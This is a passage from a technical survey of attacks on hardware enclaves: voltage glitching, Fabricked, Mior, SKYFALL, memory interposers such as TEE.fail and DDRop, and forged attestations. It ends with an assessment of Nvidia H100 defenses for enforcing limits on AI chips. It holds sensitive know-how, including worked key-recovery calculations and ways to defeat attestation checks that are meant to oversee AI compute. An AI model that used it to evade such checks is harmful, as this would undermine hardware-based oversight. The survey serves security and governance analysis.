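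One wrong RSA signature can be enough to reveal a private key. An RSA public key contains a number $N = pq$, and anyone who learns the secret primes $p$ and $q$ can compute the private key. To save time, programs usually calculate a signature separately modulo $p$ and modulo $q$, then combine the halves. If a fault spoils only the half for $q$, the faulty signature $s'$ of a message $m$ still satisfies $s'^e \equiv m$ modulo $p$, where $e$ is the public exponent, but not modulo $q$. It follows that

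$$\gcd(s'^e - m,\ N) = p$$

In a small example, $p = 11$, $q = 17$, $N = 187$, $e = 3$ and $m = 5$. The correct signature is 113. If the half computed modulo $q$ comes out as 12 instead of 11, the combined signature is 80. The attacker computes $80^3 - 5 = 511{,}995$, whose greatest common divisor with 187 is 11, and divides 187 by 11 to get 17. The same calculation is quick with real keys hundreds of digits long.

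Murdock and colleagues recovered RSA keys this way. They also recovered AES keys in minutes by comparing a few correct and faulty encryptions, and showed that a wrong multiplication could make a correct program use the wrong memory address and write secrets outside the enclave. An enclave can check each RSA signature before releasing it, but programmers can't easily check every address calculation. Two other groups independently discovered similar attacks on Intel processors.

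Intel issued microcode and firmware updates that let owners disable the voltage control. Attestations then showed whether it was disabled, so customers could refuse to trust a machine on which it was still active. People who had undervolted their laptops for ordinary reasons lost the feature on many models.

The update blocked the software route, but the processor still set its voltage by sending commands over a few motherboard wires to a separate chip, the voltage regulator. The regulator did not check where commands came from. In November 2020, Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues published VoltPillager, a small device costing about $30 that sent its own commands over these wires. With it, they repeated Plundervolt's key-recovery attacks on machines that had Intel's fix. Buhren and Krachenfels later used the same approach against AMD's secure processor.

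Intel replied that SGX's threat model, the list of attacks it was meant to resist, did not include opening the case and tampering with the hardware, and that it had not designed the Plundervolt fix to stop such attacks. Chen and colleagues questioned whether customers should then trust SGX on a cloud company's servers, since the company's staff can open the case.

Intel's answer is consistent with its description of the Plundervolt fix, but it means SGX is designed to stop some physical attacks and not others that cost $30. Wilke describes enclaves as meant to protect against people with physical access as well as against software, and says the main purpose of memory encryption is to stop someone from reading data directly from the memory modules. A customer could therefore reasonably have expected protection from a cloud employee with a soldering iron.

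In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD similarly says that it plans no fix for an attack that uses a device on the memory bus, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

### Fabricked

AMD could not exclude the software attacks that researchers published in 2026 from SEV-SNP's threat model, because an attacker needed only powers that SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand. SEV-SNP treats both the hypervisor (the cloud company's program that runs and manages virtual machines) and the UEFI (the motherboard's start-up firmware) as untrusted.

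SEV-SNP depends on a table in main memory, the Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each page and what they may do with it. AMD's secure processor fills in this table during start-up. Some of the entries protect the memory that holds the table, so the hypervisor cannot change it later.

In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde stopped the secure processor from filling in the table. AMD's server processors consist of several pieces of silicon connected by a network that sends each memory request either to main memory or to a device. The UEFI sets some of the network's rules and is then supposed to lock them. The researchers altered the UEFI to skip the lock, and the secure processor did not check that the lock was on. The network also applied the device rules first to the secure processor's requests, even those for main memory. By adding a device rule that covered the table's addresses,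 the researchers diverted the secure processor's writes so that they were never stored. Start-up appeared to succeed, but the table kept the contents the hypervisor had given it.

The hypervisor could then change the table and, through it, a protected page containing the virtual machine's settings. One setting allows debugging, which lets the hypervisor ask the secure processor to decrypt the virtual machine's memory. The page was encrypted, so the researchers could not simply write a 1 into it. But the encryption had no check for altered data. When they replaced a 16-byte block with arbitrary values, it decrypted to effectively random bits, and the debugging bit had a 50% chance of being on. On average this should take

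$$\frac{1}{0.5} = 2$$

attempts, and over 1,006 experiments the researchers needed 1.97. The whole process took 1.59 milliseconds on average. In the worst case it took 21 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance, a run that long would appear in only about one in a thousand sets of 1,006 experiments, so the attempts may not be quite as random as the explanation implies.

Forging an attestation was simpler. The secure processor measures a virtual machine once, when it starts, and stores the result in the same protected page. The researchers started an approved virtual machine, copied its encrypted measurement, and pasted it into the page of a malicious one. In every attempt, the secure processor then signed a report that the malicious machine was running the approved software.

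Unlike Foreshadow and SGAxe, Fabricked leaves the attestation key in the chip. An attacker can make a genuine processor sign false statements but cannot extract the key to sign them elsewhere.

Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about the flaw on 3 August 2025. According to AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), AMD released the first fix on 26 November and the bulletin on 14 April 2026, so server owners had several months to update before AMD published the details. The researchers tested only a Zen 5 processor, and AMD's summary lists only "some Zen 5-based products", but AMD also lists fixes for the older 7003, 8004 and 9004 series. In the summary, AMD describes a possible loss of integrity but does not mention that an attacker could read a customer's data.

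### Mior and SKYFALL

Mior, from the same research group at ETH Zurich, also redirected the secure processor's writes during start-up, but exploited a separate flaw. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers sent the writes to the memory of a graphics card they controlled. They believe the secure processor reads the values back to check them, and the card could return what it had received. The hypervisor could then enable debugging and read or change a virtual machine's memory, which worked in all 1,000 attempts. The researchers also copied an approved measurement into a malicious virtual machine, as in Fabricked. An optional feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor did not stop either attack.

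XCA's *Mior* (2026) calls the attack "software-only". An attacker doesn't have to open the case if the server already has a suitable card, but otherwise someone would have to install one. The team tested one Zen 5 processor and considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected.

SKYFALL returned to the cache. An AMD processor saves time by guessing where in its first-level cache a piece of data is, using a short hash of the address. Because the hash is short, different addresses can share one. If an attacker reads an address $v$ whose hash matches that of a protected address $p$,

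$$h(v) = h(p), \qquad v \ne p$$

the processor may briefly use the protected data before the full address check rejects them. Researchers had already exploited such matches between the virtual addresses that programs use. *SKYFALL* shows that the processor also computes these hashes for physical addresses and for some of its own internal memory, which put more secrets within reach.

The hypervisor got a customer's data into the cache by making a virtual machine fail to start. By then the processor had loaded part of the machine's saved state, which it left in the cache without its usual clean-up. The researchers, from ETH Zurich and Google, recovered register values and a disk-encryption key. To get the key, they modified the virtual machine to pause while the key was in its registers, which a real attacker, such as a cloud company, could not do. According to The Hacker News, they think an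 attacker could instead single-step the virtual machine until the key appeared. Single-stepping is well established. Wilke had already published a reusable tool for it on AMD processors, which other researchers have adopted.

| Attack | Access needed | What the researchers obtained | AMD's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Control of the hypervisor and UEFI | Reading and writing of virtual machines' memory; false attestations | Firmware for the main server products, November and December 2025 |
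| Mior | Control of the hypervisor and UEFI, plus a device such as a graphics card | Reading and writing of virtual machines' memory; false attestations | Secure-processor firmware dated 12 August 2026; firmware for server makers planned for December |
| SKYFALL | Control of the hypervisor | Register values and a disk-encryption key from virtual machines; decrypted microcode; protected firmware memory | Microcode dated 12 August 2026; firmware for server makers planned for November |

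Mior worked against firmware from both before and after the Fabricked fix. As with Foreshadow and SGAxe, fixing one flaw did not stop researchers from soon reaching the same kind of secret through another.

### Traces and patches

The attacks that run purely as software leave no mark on the processor or the board. The cache contents that reveal a secret disappear within moments, or at the latest when the power goes off. A hypervisor or operating system could record unusual activity, such as thousands of interruptions of one enclave or repeated failures to start a virtual machine, but the attacker controls that software and its logs.

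Fabricked and Mior require altered start-up firmware, which stays in a flash chip until somebody replaces it. An inspector could detect the change by comparing the chip's contents with the official firmware, unless the operator had already restored it. The graphics card used in Mior would not stand out in an AI server. The customer is less likely to notice from inside the virtual machine. Schlüter and colleagues state that the virtual machine cannot detect failed attempts to turn on debugging, or that debugging is on, because it requested its attestation before the change.

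VoltPillager is easier to find, because its wires must reach the connection between the processor and the voltage regulator. But an attacker who has extracted a key can remove the device and leave little more than solder marks, as with the glitch on AMD's processors.

Once developed, a software attack takes very little effort to repeat. Fabricked's changes to the Linux kernel took 223 lines of code, and the program that turned on debugging took 226. The researchers published both. An operator with 10,000 identical servers could install the altered firmware and kernel on all of them with the tools it already uses for updates, whereas VoltPillager would require someone to open the case of each one.

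The manufacturer can distribute a patch just as easily, but an operator who wants to keep using the flaw has no reason to install it. Attestation lets customers insist on the patch. AMD's bulletin on Fabricked lists the minimum firmware version that each product should report, and a customer can refuse to send data to a server that reports an older one. If a chip enforces a limit without reporting its firmware version to anyone, its owner can keep the flawed firmware without an outsider noticing.

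## Devices inserted between processor and memory

Firmware updates repaired most of the SGX and SEV-SNP flaws described so far, but no update can change the circuit that encrypts a server's memory. Since 2024, researchers have repeatedly shown that an attacker with brief physical access to the memory modules can defeat this encryption. Most used a memory interposer, a small circuit board placed between a processor and its memory module to read or alter the traffic. The cheapest of these boards cost less than $50. Several of the attacks produced forged attestations.

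### Why servers encrypt memory without freshness

The first version of SGX also used its freshness counters in the encryption, so a block's ciphertext changed with every write even if the data had not. The counters added memory traffic, because the processor might have to fetch several levels of the counter tree to check one block.

*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025) explains why Intel gave this up on servers. All four authors worked at Intel, which first published the paper in 2021. Each extra level of the tree multiplies the memory it can protect by eight. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues), Intel wanted to go from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, which is 2,048 times as much. Three more levels would have given a factor of only $8^3 = 512$, so Intel would have needed four, and each could add another trip to memory. Without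 extra levels, Intel would have needed 2,048 times as much storage on the chip. Intel removed the tree, which left only the small delay from encryption.

Current server enclaves from both Intel and AMD use encryption that depends only on the key, the data and the address. For a 16-byte block of data $P$ at address $a$, the ciphertext is

$$C = E_k(P \oplus T_a) \oplus T_a$$

where $E_k$ is the AES cipher with key $k$, $\oplus$ flips the bits of one value wherever the other has a 1, and $T_a$ is a secret value derived from the address. $T_a$ makes the same data look different at different addresses. But nothing in the formula changes over time, so the encryption is deterministic: the same data at the same address always give the same ciphertext. Someone watching the memory can therefore tell when an earlier value returns.

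Because there is no counter, old ciphertext also remains valid. If an attacker writes it back to its original address, the processor decrypts it to the old data and reports no error.

### From matching ciphertexts to a signing key

Repeated ciphertexts can reveal a signing key. Many signature schemes use a new secret number $k$ (unrelated to the encryption key above) for each signature. Suppose $k$ has 256 bits and the program processes them four at a time. Four bits have 16 possible values, so the program prepares a table of 16 entries, all computed from public information. At each step, it copies the entry that matches the next four bits into a working variable.

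A program can defeat the cache attacks on SGX described earlier by reading all 16 entries every time. But it still always writes the chosen entry to a variable at the same address. That variable can hold only 16 values, so it has only 16 possible ciphertexts.

If the attacker knows which ciphertext belongs to which entry and sees the one for entry 11, the four bits must be 1011. The routine has 64 steps, so the attacker learns

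$$64 \times 4 = 256 \text{ bits}$$

which is all of $k$. Preparing this list of ciphertexts is feasible because the entries are public. Johnson and colleagues note that all SGX enclaves on a machine share one encryption key, so an attacker could in principle have their own enclave write the 16 values at the right address. Even without the list, the attacker could see which steps used the same entry. That would leave at most $16!$, or about 21 trillion, ways of assigning the ciphertexts to the entries, few enough to search.

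The rest is school algebra. In ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, a signature consists of two public numbers, $r$ and $s$, where

$$s = k^{-1}(h + rd) \bmod n$$

Here $h$ is the hash of the message, $d$ is the secret signing key and $n$ is a public constant. Anyone who knows $k$ can solve for the key:

$$d = r^{-1}(sk - h) \bmod n$$

As a small example, suppose $n = 101$, $h = 20$, $r = 45$ and $s = 82$, and the attacker has learned that $k = 37$. Then $sk - h = 3{,}014$, which leaves a remainder of 85 when divided by 101. Since $45 \times 9 = 405$ leaves a remainder of 1, dividing by 45 is the same as multiplying by 9. Multiplying 85 by 9 gives 765, which leaves a remainder of 58, and this is the signing key. The attacker needs only one signature, and a computer can do the calculation with full-size numbers in a fraction of a second.

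### Six attacks from 2020 to 2026

DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory. The costs in the table cover equipment only, not the server or the researchers' time.

| Attack | Memory | Equipment | What the researchers read or altered | Forged attestation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membuster (2020) | DDR4 | About $170,000 | Read the addresses that SGX enclaves used | No |
| BadRAM (2024) | DDR4 and DDR5 | About $10 | Read and replaced encrypted memory of AMD virtual machines | Yes, for AMD SEV-SNP |
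| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under $50 | Read and changed data in SGX enclaves; replayed AMD ciphertext | Yes, for AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Read ciphertext and recovered an SGX attestation key | Yes, for Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Read ciphertext and recovered Intel's certification key for a machine | Yes, for Intel SGX and TDX |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Discarded writes, then read and changed memory of TDX virtual machines | Yes, for Intel TDX |

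*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2019) introduced Membuster, an attack on the older SGX. That version's counters prevented attackers from matching or replaying ciphertexts, but the processor sent memory addresses unencrypted. A spelling checker looks up each word at an address that depends on the word, so the sequence of addresses reveals much of the text. The researchers recovered most of the sensitive data from a spelling checker and a database program, using a single run of each.

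The $170,000 reported in Membuster is the purchase price of one analyser, the instrument that records the traffic. Chuang and colleagues cite it as evidence that people had vastly overestimated the cost of such attacks. But Membuster also lists analysers for rent at $6,500 and $8,000 a month. These could record only about a second of traffic at a time, compared with 14 seconds for the expensive one. Still, the financial barrier in 2020 was probably lower than the usual comparison suggests. The larger change since then is that an attack yields more, because removing the counters made the data themselves vulnerable.

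### Two addresses for one memory cell

BadRAM did not need an interposer. A memory module carries a small chip that tells the computer the module's size at start-up, and the researchers changed its contents. Suppose a 16-gigabyte module reports 32 gigabytes. The processor then uses addresses that are one bit too long, and the module ignores the extra bit, so an address $a$ reaches the cell

$$\text{cell}(a) = a \bmod 16\ \text{GB}$$

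Addresses at 1 gigabyte and 17 gigabytes now refer to the same cell. Such a pair is called an alias. The processor stops the hypervisor from accessing a protected page at the first address but does not block access at the second. Through the second address, the hypervisor can save the page's ciphertext and put it back later.

BadRAM's equipment costs $10, according to SecurityWeek, and the researchers used it to break SEV-SNP, including its attestation. Johnson and colleagues at Intel had already warned that memory aliases would let malicious software bypass SGX's access checks once the counters were gone, and they described a start-up test to detect aliases. According to KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on BadRAM, Intel and AMD have since issued software fixes.

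Battering RAM evades such tests with an interposer that passes all addresses through unchanged while the server starts. When a switch is flipped afterwards, the interposer "silently redirects protected addresses to attacker-controlled locations" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). *Supporting Intel SGX* had acknowledged that no added hardware could detect aliases between two protected addresses while the machine was running, so Intel tested for them only at start-up.

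The consequences were worse for SGX because its enclaves shared an encryption key. An attacker's own enclave could reach another enclave's memory through an alias, and the processor would decrypt the data for it. Keysight (2025) reports that Battering RAM could read and write any data in SGX enclaves and falsify attestations for AMD's virtual machines.

WireTap, an attack that researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue published at about the same time, only observed memory traffic. It used ciphertext matching to recover the secret number that SGX's quoting enclave had used to produce a signature, and from that number it derived the attestation key. According to Cyber Security News' *New WireTap Attack Break Server SGX To Exfiltrate Sensitive Data*, the researchers showed that hobbyists can carry out such attacks for less than $1,000. The researchers said that the key allows "any hacker to masquerade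 as genuine SGX hardware" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

### TEE.fail and Intel's certification key

Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on DDR4. Within a month, Chuang and colleagues extended WireTap to DDR5 with TEE.fail, despite DDR5's higher speed. They built their interposer with tweezers and simple soldering irons and recorded the traffic with an outdated second-hand analyser.

The researchers' equipment could watch only one memory channel, but Intel requires at least eight memory modules, with 16 channels between them, before SGX or TDX will switch on. The researchers altered the operating system to place the memory they wanted on the channel they were watching. They also emptied the cache so that the data had to travel over the wires, and paused the enclave at chosen moments to keep it in step with the analyser. An attacker who could reach the memory but did not control the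 operating system would find this much harder.

They aimed at an Intel enclave that holds a machine's Provisioning Certification Key. Intel certifies this key, the key certifies the attestation keys made on the machine, and an attestation key signs the statement that a customer receives:

$$\text{Intel} \rightarrow \text{certification key} \rightarrow \text{attestation key} \rightarrow \text{statement}$$

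An attacker who has the certification key can create an attestation key on any computer and certify it. Customers who check the certificate chain back to Intel will find every signature valid. SGX and TDX use the same enclave to certify attestation keys, so an attacker can forge attestations for both with one stolen key. The researchers extracted the certification key by observing a single signing operation on a machine that had all of Intel's updates and that Intel reported as fully trusted.

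AMD's attestation keys were not exposed in the same way. Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor* that an attacker can take the key from memory on SGX and TDX because those designs keep it there. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, Chuang and colleagues instead recovered signing keys from a common encryption library running inside a virtual machine. The feature AMD had added to hide ciphertext from the hypervisor cannot hide it from a board on the memory wires. However, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a separate software attack that extracted the secret from which AMD's Zen 3 server processors derive their attestation keys.

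Some products would have been vulnerable even if Intel's certification key had been better protected. Chuang and colleagues attacked Secret Network, a blockchain whose master key researchers had already extracted in 2022. They read one machine's private key directly from the network's own enclave and used it to get the master key, without forging an attestation. They also attacked BuilderNet, which uses TDX to assemble blocks of transactions for Ethereum and processes millions of dollars a month. A dishonest operator could use the attack to see other people's transactions and trade ahead of them without detection.

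### How an unprotected workload passed Nvidia's check

A customer who wants to run a private AI model on a rented GPU needs two attestations. The first, from the processor, shows that a protected virtual machine is running approved software. The second, from the GPU, shows that the GPU is genuine and running in Nvidia's Confidential Computing mode, which is meant to protect the data sent to it. The customer also has to know that this GPU is the one attached to the virtual machine. Software inside the virtual machine is responsible for that connection, and the customer trusts the software because the processor has attested to it.

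TEE.fail broke this arrangement at the processor. With the stolen Intel key, the researchers could forge an attestation for an unprotected virtual machine. Software in that virtual machine could then present a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer. Each attestation passed its own check, but the customer had no reliable evidence that they came from different machines.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala Network for running ordinary software under TDX. They attacked two applications built with it, one for programming notebooks and one for language model chat. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while the work ran without protection, so the operator could read the customer's data.

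The attack shows that a valid GPU signature is weak evidence about where a particular computation ran. It provides no evidence that someone could forge a GPU's signature, because the researchers did not extract a key from an Nvidia GPU or tap its memory. That memory sits inside the GPU's package and is harder to reach.

### DDRop and the writes that never arrive

DDR5 also changed the format of the commands that the processor sends to memory, which blocked Battering RAM's way of creating aliases. For about a year, the published interposer attacks on DDR5 could only observe memory traffic, not change it. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) overcame this by discarding writes instead of redirecting them. The attack uses a board that makes a command look faulty, so that the memory module rejects it. The board also blocks the signal that would report the error. The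 processor carries on as if the new data were in memory, but the old data are still there.

To take over a TDX server, the researchers used this on a page table, which maps a virtual machine's addresses to physical memory. TDX encrypts page tables and lets only trusted firmware change them. When a virtual machine needs a new one, the firmware first fills a page of memory with empty entries.

The attacker first gets old ciphertext into that page, chosen so that it decrypts to entries the attacker wants. DDRop then discards the firmware's writes, which leaves the old ciphertext in place. It still decrypts properly, so the processor uses the attacker's entries as though the firmware had written them. A virtual machine the attacker controls can then reach any physical address in the server. This step works every time because the attacker decides exactly which writes to drop.

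With this access, the researchers repeatedly changed the encrypted settings of another customer's virtual machine until debugging turned on. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working, as in Fabricked. They could then copy the machine's memory and restore the original settings. They also used the access to replace the recorded measurement of their own malicious virtual machine with that of an approved one. TDX then produced a validly signed report containing the false measurement.

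TDX has an optional setting, called cryptographic integrity, that adds a tag to each block of data to reveal tampering. A statement by Intel quoted on Hacker News recommends it as extra protection against alias attacks such as Battering RAM. But the tag lacks the counter that the first version of SGX used. In simplified form, it is

$$\text{tag} = \text{MAC}_k(a, C)$$

If DDRop drops a write, the old data keep their old tag, so the two still match. According to De Meulemeester and colleagues, the setting prevents the debugging attack because that attack involves data encrypted under another virtual machine's key. It does not stop attackers from forging the measurement of their own virtual machine.

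The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, rather than only read its data. It also affects SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX. The $159 cost is based on building ten boards at once and excludes labour and design development. Later attackers can skip that development because the researchers have published the design and firmware.

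### "Out of scope"

In *TEE.fail* (2025), its notice about the attack, Intel says the research does not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD took the same position. The companies also have few ways to protect processors already in use. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them no microcode update could change the memory encryption engine. Issuing new keys, as Intel did after Foreshadow, would not help for long, since an attacker with an interposer could extract those too. Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for new hardware, since Intel discontinued the consumer version of SGX, which resisted these attacks, partly because it was slow.

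Intel had acknowledged the limitation four years before WireTap. A table by Johnson and colleagues lists no protection against physical tampering or replay in the new design, and a note below it says the encryption helps only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once, not repeatedly as the data change. A close reader could have predicted both kinds of attack, although the paper's introduction presents the technology as a way for cloud companies to tell customers "you don't have to trust us".

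Researchers object, as they did over VoltPillager, that enclaves are supposed to protect data even from the cloud company. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) makes the same point. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that the access their attack needs is easy to get. A technician who can reach the racks, or someone who intercepted the server during delivery, could install the researchers' board in minutes, and a government could compel the company to allow it.

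Chuang and colleagues object that many blockchain services accept any machine with a valid attestation, wherever it is, while Intel and AMD assume a data centre whose operator keeps attackers away from the hardware. The person running an enclave may keep it at home and have money to gain from breaking it. Some of these services had reassured users that physical attacks required a laboratory and expensive equipment.

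The vendors' exclusion of physical attacks is defensible for a customer who trusts the cloud company's staff and mainly fears hackers. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) describes the usual assurance as protection for data even when an attacker has completely compromised the operating system. An interposer does not contradict that assurance, because it requires physical access. But the exclusion would make the assurance almost worthless for a chip meant to enforce a limit on its owner, who has physical access every day.

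### Proof of where a processor is

Since the processors cannot be repaired, enclave users have started to check who controls them, which ordinary attestation does not show. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on how customers combine attestation with an encrypted internet connection. An attacker could divert a connection meant for one enclave to a compromised machine elsewhere. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems included the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

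The simplest remedy is a list of approved processors. Each processor has a permanent identity number that appears in its attestation or in the manufacturer's certificate, and a customer can refuse to send secrets to any processor not on the list. Sakurai's TEE Anchor implements the list as certificates. An organisation signs the identity numbers of the machines it controls, and customers check for a match, which adds about 5 milliseconds. The organisation can withdraw a machine's certificate when it sells the machine.

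A stolen key is of limited use because the manufacturer's certificate ties each key to the processor it came from. Someone who extracts a key from a server at home cannot use it to impersonate a processor in Microsoft's data centre. Before TEE.fail, a customer who only checked for a valid signature would have accepted a signature from either machine.

AMD and Intel offer versions of this for their own processors. AMD can issue a registered cloud company a separate type of attestation key, so the signature shows which company's machine produced it. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner sign the identity of each of its machines, much like TEE Anchor.

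Other schemes rely on evidence of where the processor is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes linking an enclave's attestation to a separate security chip that the cloud company has certified and that sits in the same server. Sakurai objects that this introduces the security chip's own weaknesses and can take about half a second. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, an industry group, keeps a public register of processors and their locations. The evidence for an entry can include a member's visit to the machine or tamper-evident radio tags, and a majority of members must approve each entry.

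All these checks transfer trust from the processor to whoever guards the building. Sakurai acknowledges this and excludes attackers who can physically reach an approved organisation's machines. A corrupt technician in an approved data centre would therefore defeat TEE Anchor. Someone who extracted a machine's key before the organisation bought it would also defeat it, unless the organisation reset the machine's keys first.

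This is often reasonable for a cloud customer, because the company has a reputation to protect and little to gain from reading one customer's data. It is much less useful to a government that wants to limit how a company uses its own AI chips, because a certificate showing that the chips are in that company's building would only confirm that the likely attacker has access to them.

### What an interposer leaves behind

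Anyone who opens the server and knows what to look for can probably find an interposer while it is installed. TEE.fail used an interposer soldered to the memory module, according to SecurityWeek. DDRop's board is more compact, but it still sits between the module and its slot.

Inserted devices have become harder to detect from outside the case. WireTap and TEE.fail slowed the memory so that cheap analysers could keep up. An operator might notice this by comparing the server's memory speed with its specification, but Lee and colleagues point out that some servers let the owner lower the speed in their start-up settings, so slow memory does not prove an attack. DDRop runs at full speed, so this comparison would not reveal it. It also blocks the error signal for each write it discards, which keeps those errors out of the server's logs.

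Start-up tests also fail to detect a board that stays inactive until they finish. The Battering RAM board behaves like an ordinary connection during these tests, and KU Leuven says that attackers can carry out the attack "without leaving any trace". That is a fair description of the processor and its records, but the board itself stays in the machine until somebody removes it.

How long the board must stay in place depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who uses DDRop to forge measurements needs it there whenever a new malicious virtual machine starts, so a surprise inspection has some chance of finding it. With WireTap or TEE.fail, the attacker can remove the board as soon as the key has been extracted, then replace the soldered memory module with a new one. An inspector who arrived the next day would find an ordinary server with an undamaged processor, even though another computer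 could still use the key to sign statements in that processor's name.

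## How far the record applies to AI accelerators

An AI accelerator has no slot for a memory interposer, because its memory sits inside the same package as the processor. Most of the other documented attacks exploit parts that an accelerator has, such as fuses, a boot ROM, signed firmware and an outside power supply. It is harder to establish whether those attacks would work on an accelerator, because outsiders know little about the chips' defenses.

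### What protects a current Nvidia data-centre GPU

Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the fuses of each H100, its 2022 data-centre GPU. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) worked out much of the rest of the design in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting traffic between Nvidia's software and the GPU and comparing it with Nvidia's patents.

The H100 contains several small control processors that start one after another. The first runs from a boot ROM and checks Nvidia's signature on its own firmware. On some boards a separate security microcontroller, made by Microchip, checks that firmware too. The next processor manages the GPU, and the owner's computer supplies its firmware as part of the ordinary driver. The first processor then verifies the opening part of this firmware, which verifies the rest.

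For attestation, the GPU combines a fused secret $s$ with measurements $m$ of its firmware to produce its attestation key:

$$sk = f(s, m)$$

Altered firmware should produce a different key. The fused identity key certifies the attestation key. The customer's software asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of the certificates, then compares the GPU's measurements with reference values from Nvidia.

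The H100 also has a confidential mode, which encrypts data travelling between the processor and the GPU and stops the host computer from reading the GPU's protected memory. The encryption uses a counter that advances with each message, so an attacker can't replay an old one. This gives the link the freshness that server memory lacks. The mode also hides most of the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million register addresses and found that about 8% returned a non-zero value in ordinary mode, compared with 0.02%, or 1,042 addresses, in confidential mode. No public document explains what those 1,042 registers do.

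Confidential mode is optional and is meant to protect a customer's data from the company that operates the server. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that it slowed the newer B200 by 1–3% when running well-configured models and by 10–13% when training on eight GPUs. A limit on the owner would have to hold whether or not the owner switched this mode on, so it would rely mainly on the fuses and the signed firmware.

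RAND's 2024 report on hardware-enabled governance found that these existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack", as Ansari quotes it. Nvidia designed them for cloud computers that several customers share. Gu and colleagues likewise say that confidential mode's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe its wiring or memory.

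It is unclear which control processor does what. An Nvidia talk described the first processor as handling attestation, but Nvidia's patents assign that job to another. The account of the order in which the processors start comes from an Nvidia engineer's post on a developer forum. Gu and colleagues could not assess how well the mode protects data sent by CUDA, Nvidia's main programming software, because that code is closed. These gaps don't show that the design is weak, but a regulator who wanted to know how the boot ROM would respond to a glitch would have to ask Nvidia.

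### Which attacks carry over

The memory inside the package is harder to reach than a memory module, but an attacker who reached it would find readable data. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) explain in *CloakLM* that confidential mode controls who may read this memory but does not encrypt it, because the GPU reads a model's weights constantly and encryption would slow every read too much. Gu and colleagues agree that the data must be unencrypted while the GPU works on them. Asad and Grunseid write in their introduction that data stay encrypted in GPU memory, but their own breakdown of what the mode encrypts covers only the links and the command channel.

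This matters for enforcing limits on the chip's owner as well as for protecting a customer's privacy. The H100 copies most of its management firmware into the GPU's memory and verifies it there, so someone who could change that memory after the check might be able to alter the running firmware without forging a signature. Doing this with probes would require opening the package without breaking the chip, which Gu and colleagues consider very risky.

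The server around the GPU remains exposed to interposers because its main processor still uses memory modules. TEE.fail exploited this to get an unprotected workload past Nvidia's attestation without attacking the GPU.

Voltage glitching applies more directly. Regulators on the circuit board supply the GPU's voltage, and the owner can reach them. Researchers have already glitched other Nvidia chips, including the Tegra X2. A data-centre GPU would probably be harder to glitch, because it draws hundreds of watts and its board therefore has many capacitors that smooth out brief drops. The attacker would also have to find out which supply feeds the security processor. The Microchip controller may also force an attacker to defeat checks in two separate chips, but only some systems have one. Because the controller is on the board, an attacker could perhaps remove it if the GPU can start without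 it, and would then need to defeat only the GPU's own check.

A larger chip is harder to attack with a laser. The H100's silicon covers about 814 square millimetres, roughly 150 times the area of the RP2350. A blind scan in one-micrometre steps at one pulse a second would take about 26 years, compared with 64 days for the RP2350. Photographing the light the chip emits would shorten the search, as it did for Ledger Donjon. The H100 also has nearly 100 transistors in each square micrometre, so even a well-focused spot would hit many at once, making it difficult to flip one chosen bit. An attacker who only wants to spoil a comparison may not need such precision.

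Attackers might also read the fused keys. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might be able to extract the keys that location checks rely on. They propose recognising each GPU by small differences in its hardware instead, and in small tests they re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy. Each H100 has its own key, so an attacker who destroyed one to read its fuses would gain only that GPU's identity.

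Attacks that exploit flaws in the boot ROM or firmware would carry over to AI accelerators most easily, because they need no special equipment once somebody has found the flaw. Nvidia could not patch the boot ROM in GPUs it had already sold, just as it could not patch the one in the Tegra X1. It can update the firmware that runs afterwards, but that firmware accepts a lot of input from a computer the owner controls. To start the managing processor, for example, the driver sends the GPU a message containing a memory address, hashes, public keys and signatures. A mistake in the code that reads this message could let the owner take control before the signature check, as happened on the Tegra X1.

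Gu and colleagues also found a weakness in the command channel between the driver and the GPU. Confidential mode encrypts the commands, but a malicious host can still read and change much of the information about their order, so it could make the GPU skip or repeat some of them. Anyone who sent licences over this channel would need a separate safeguard against skipped or repeated commands.

### Flipping bits in GPU memory

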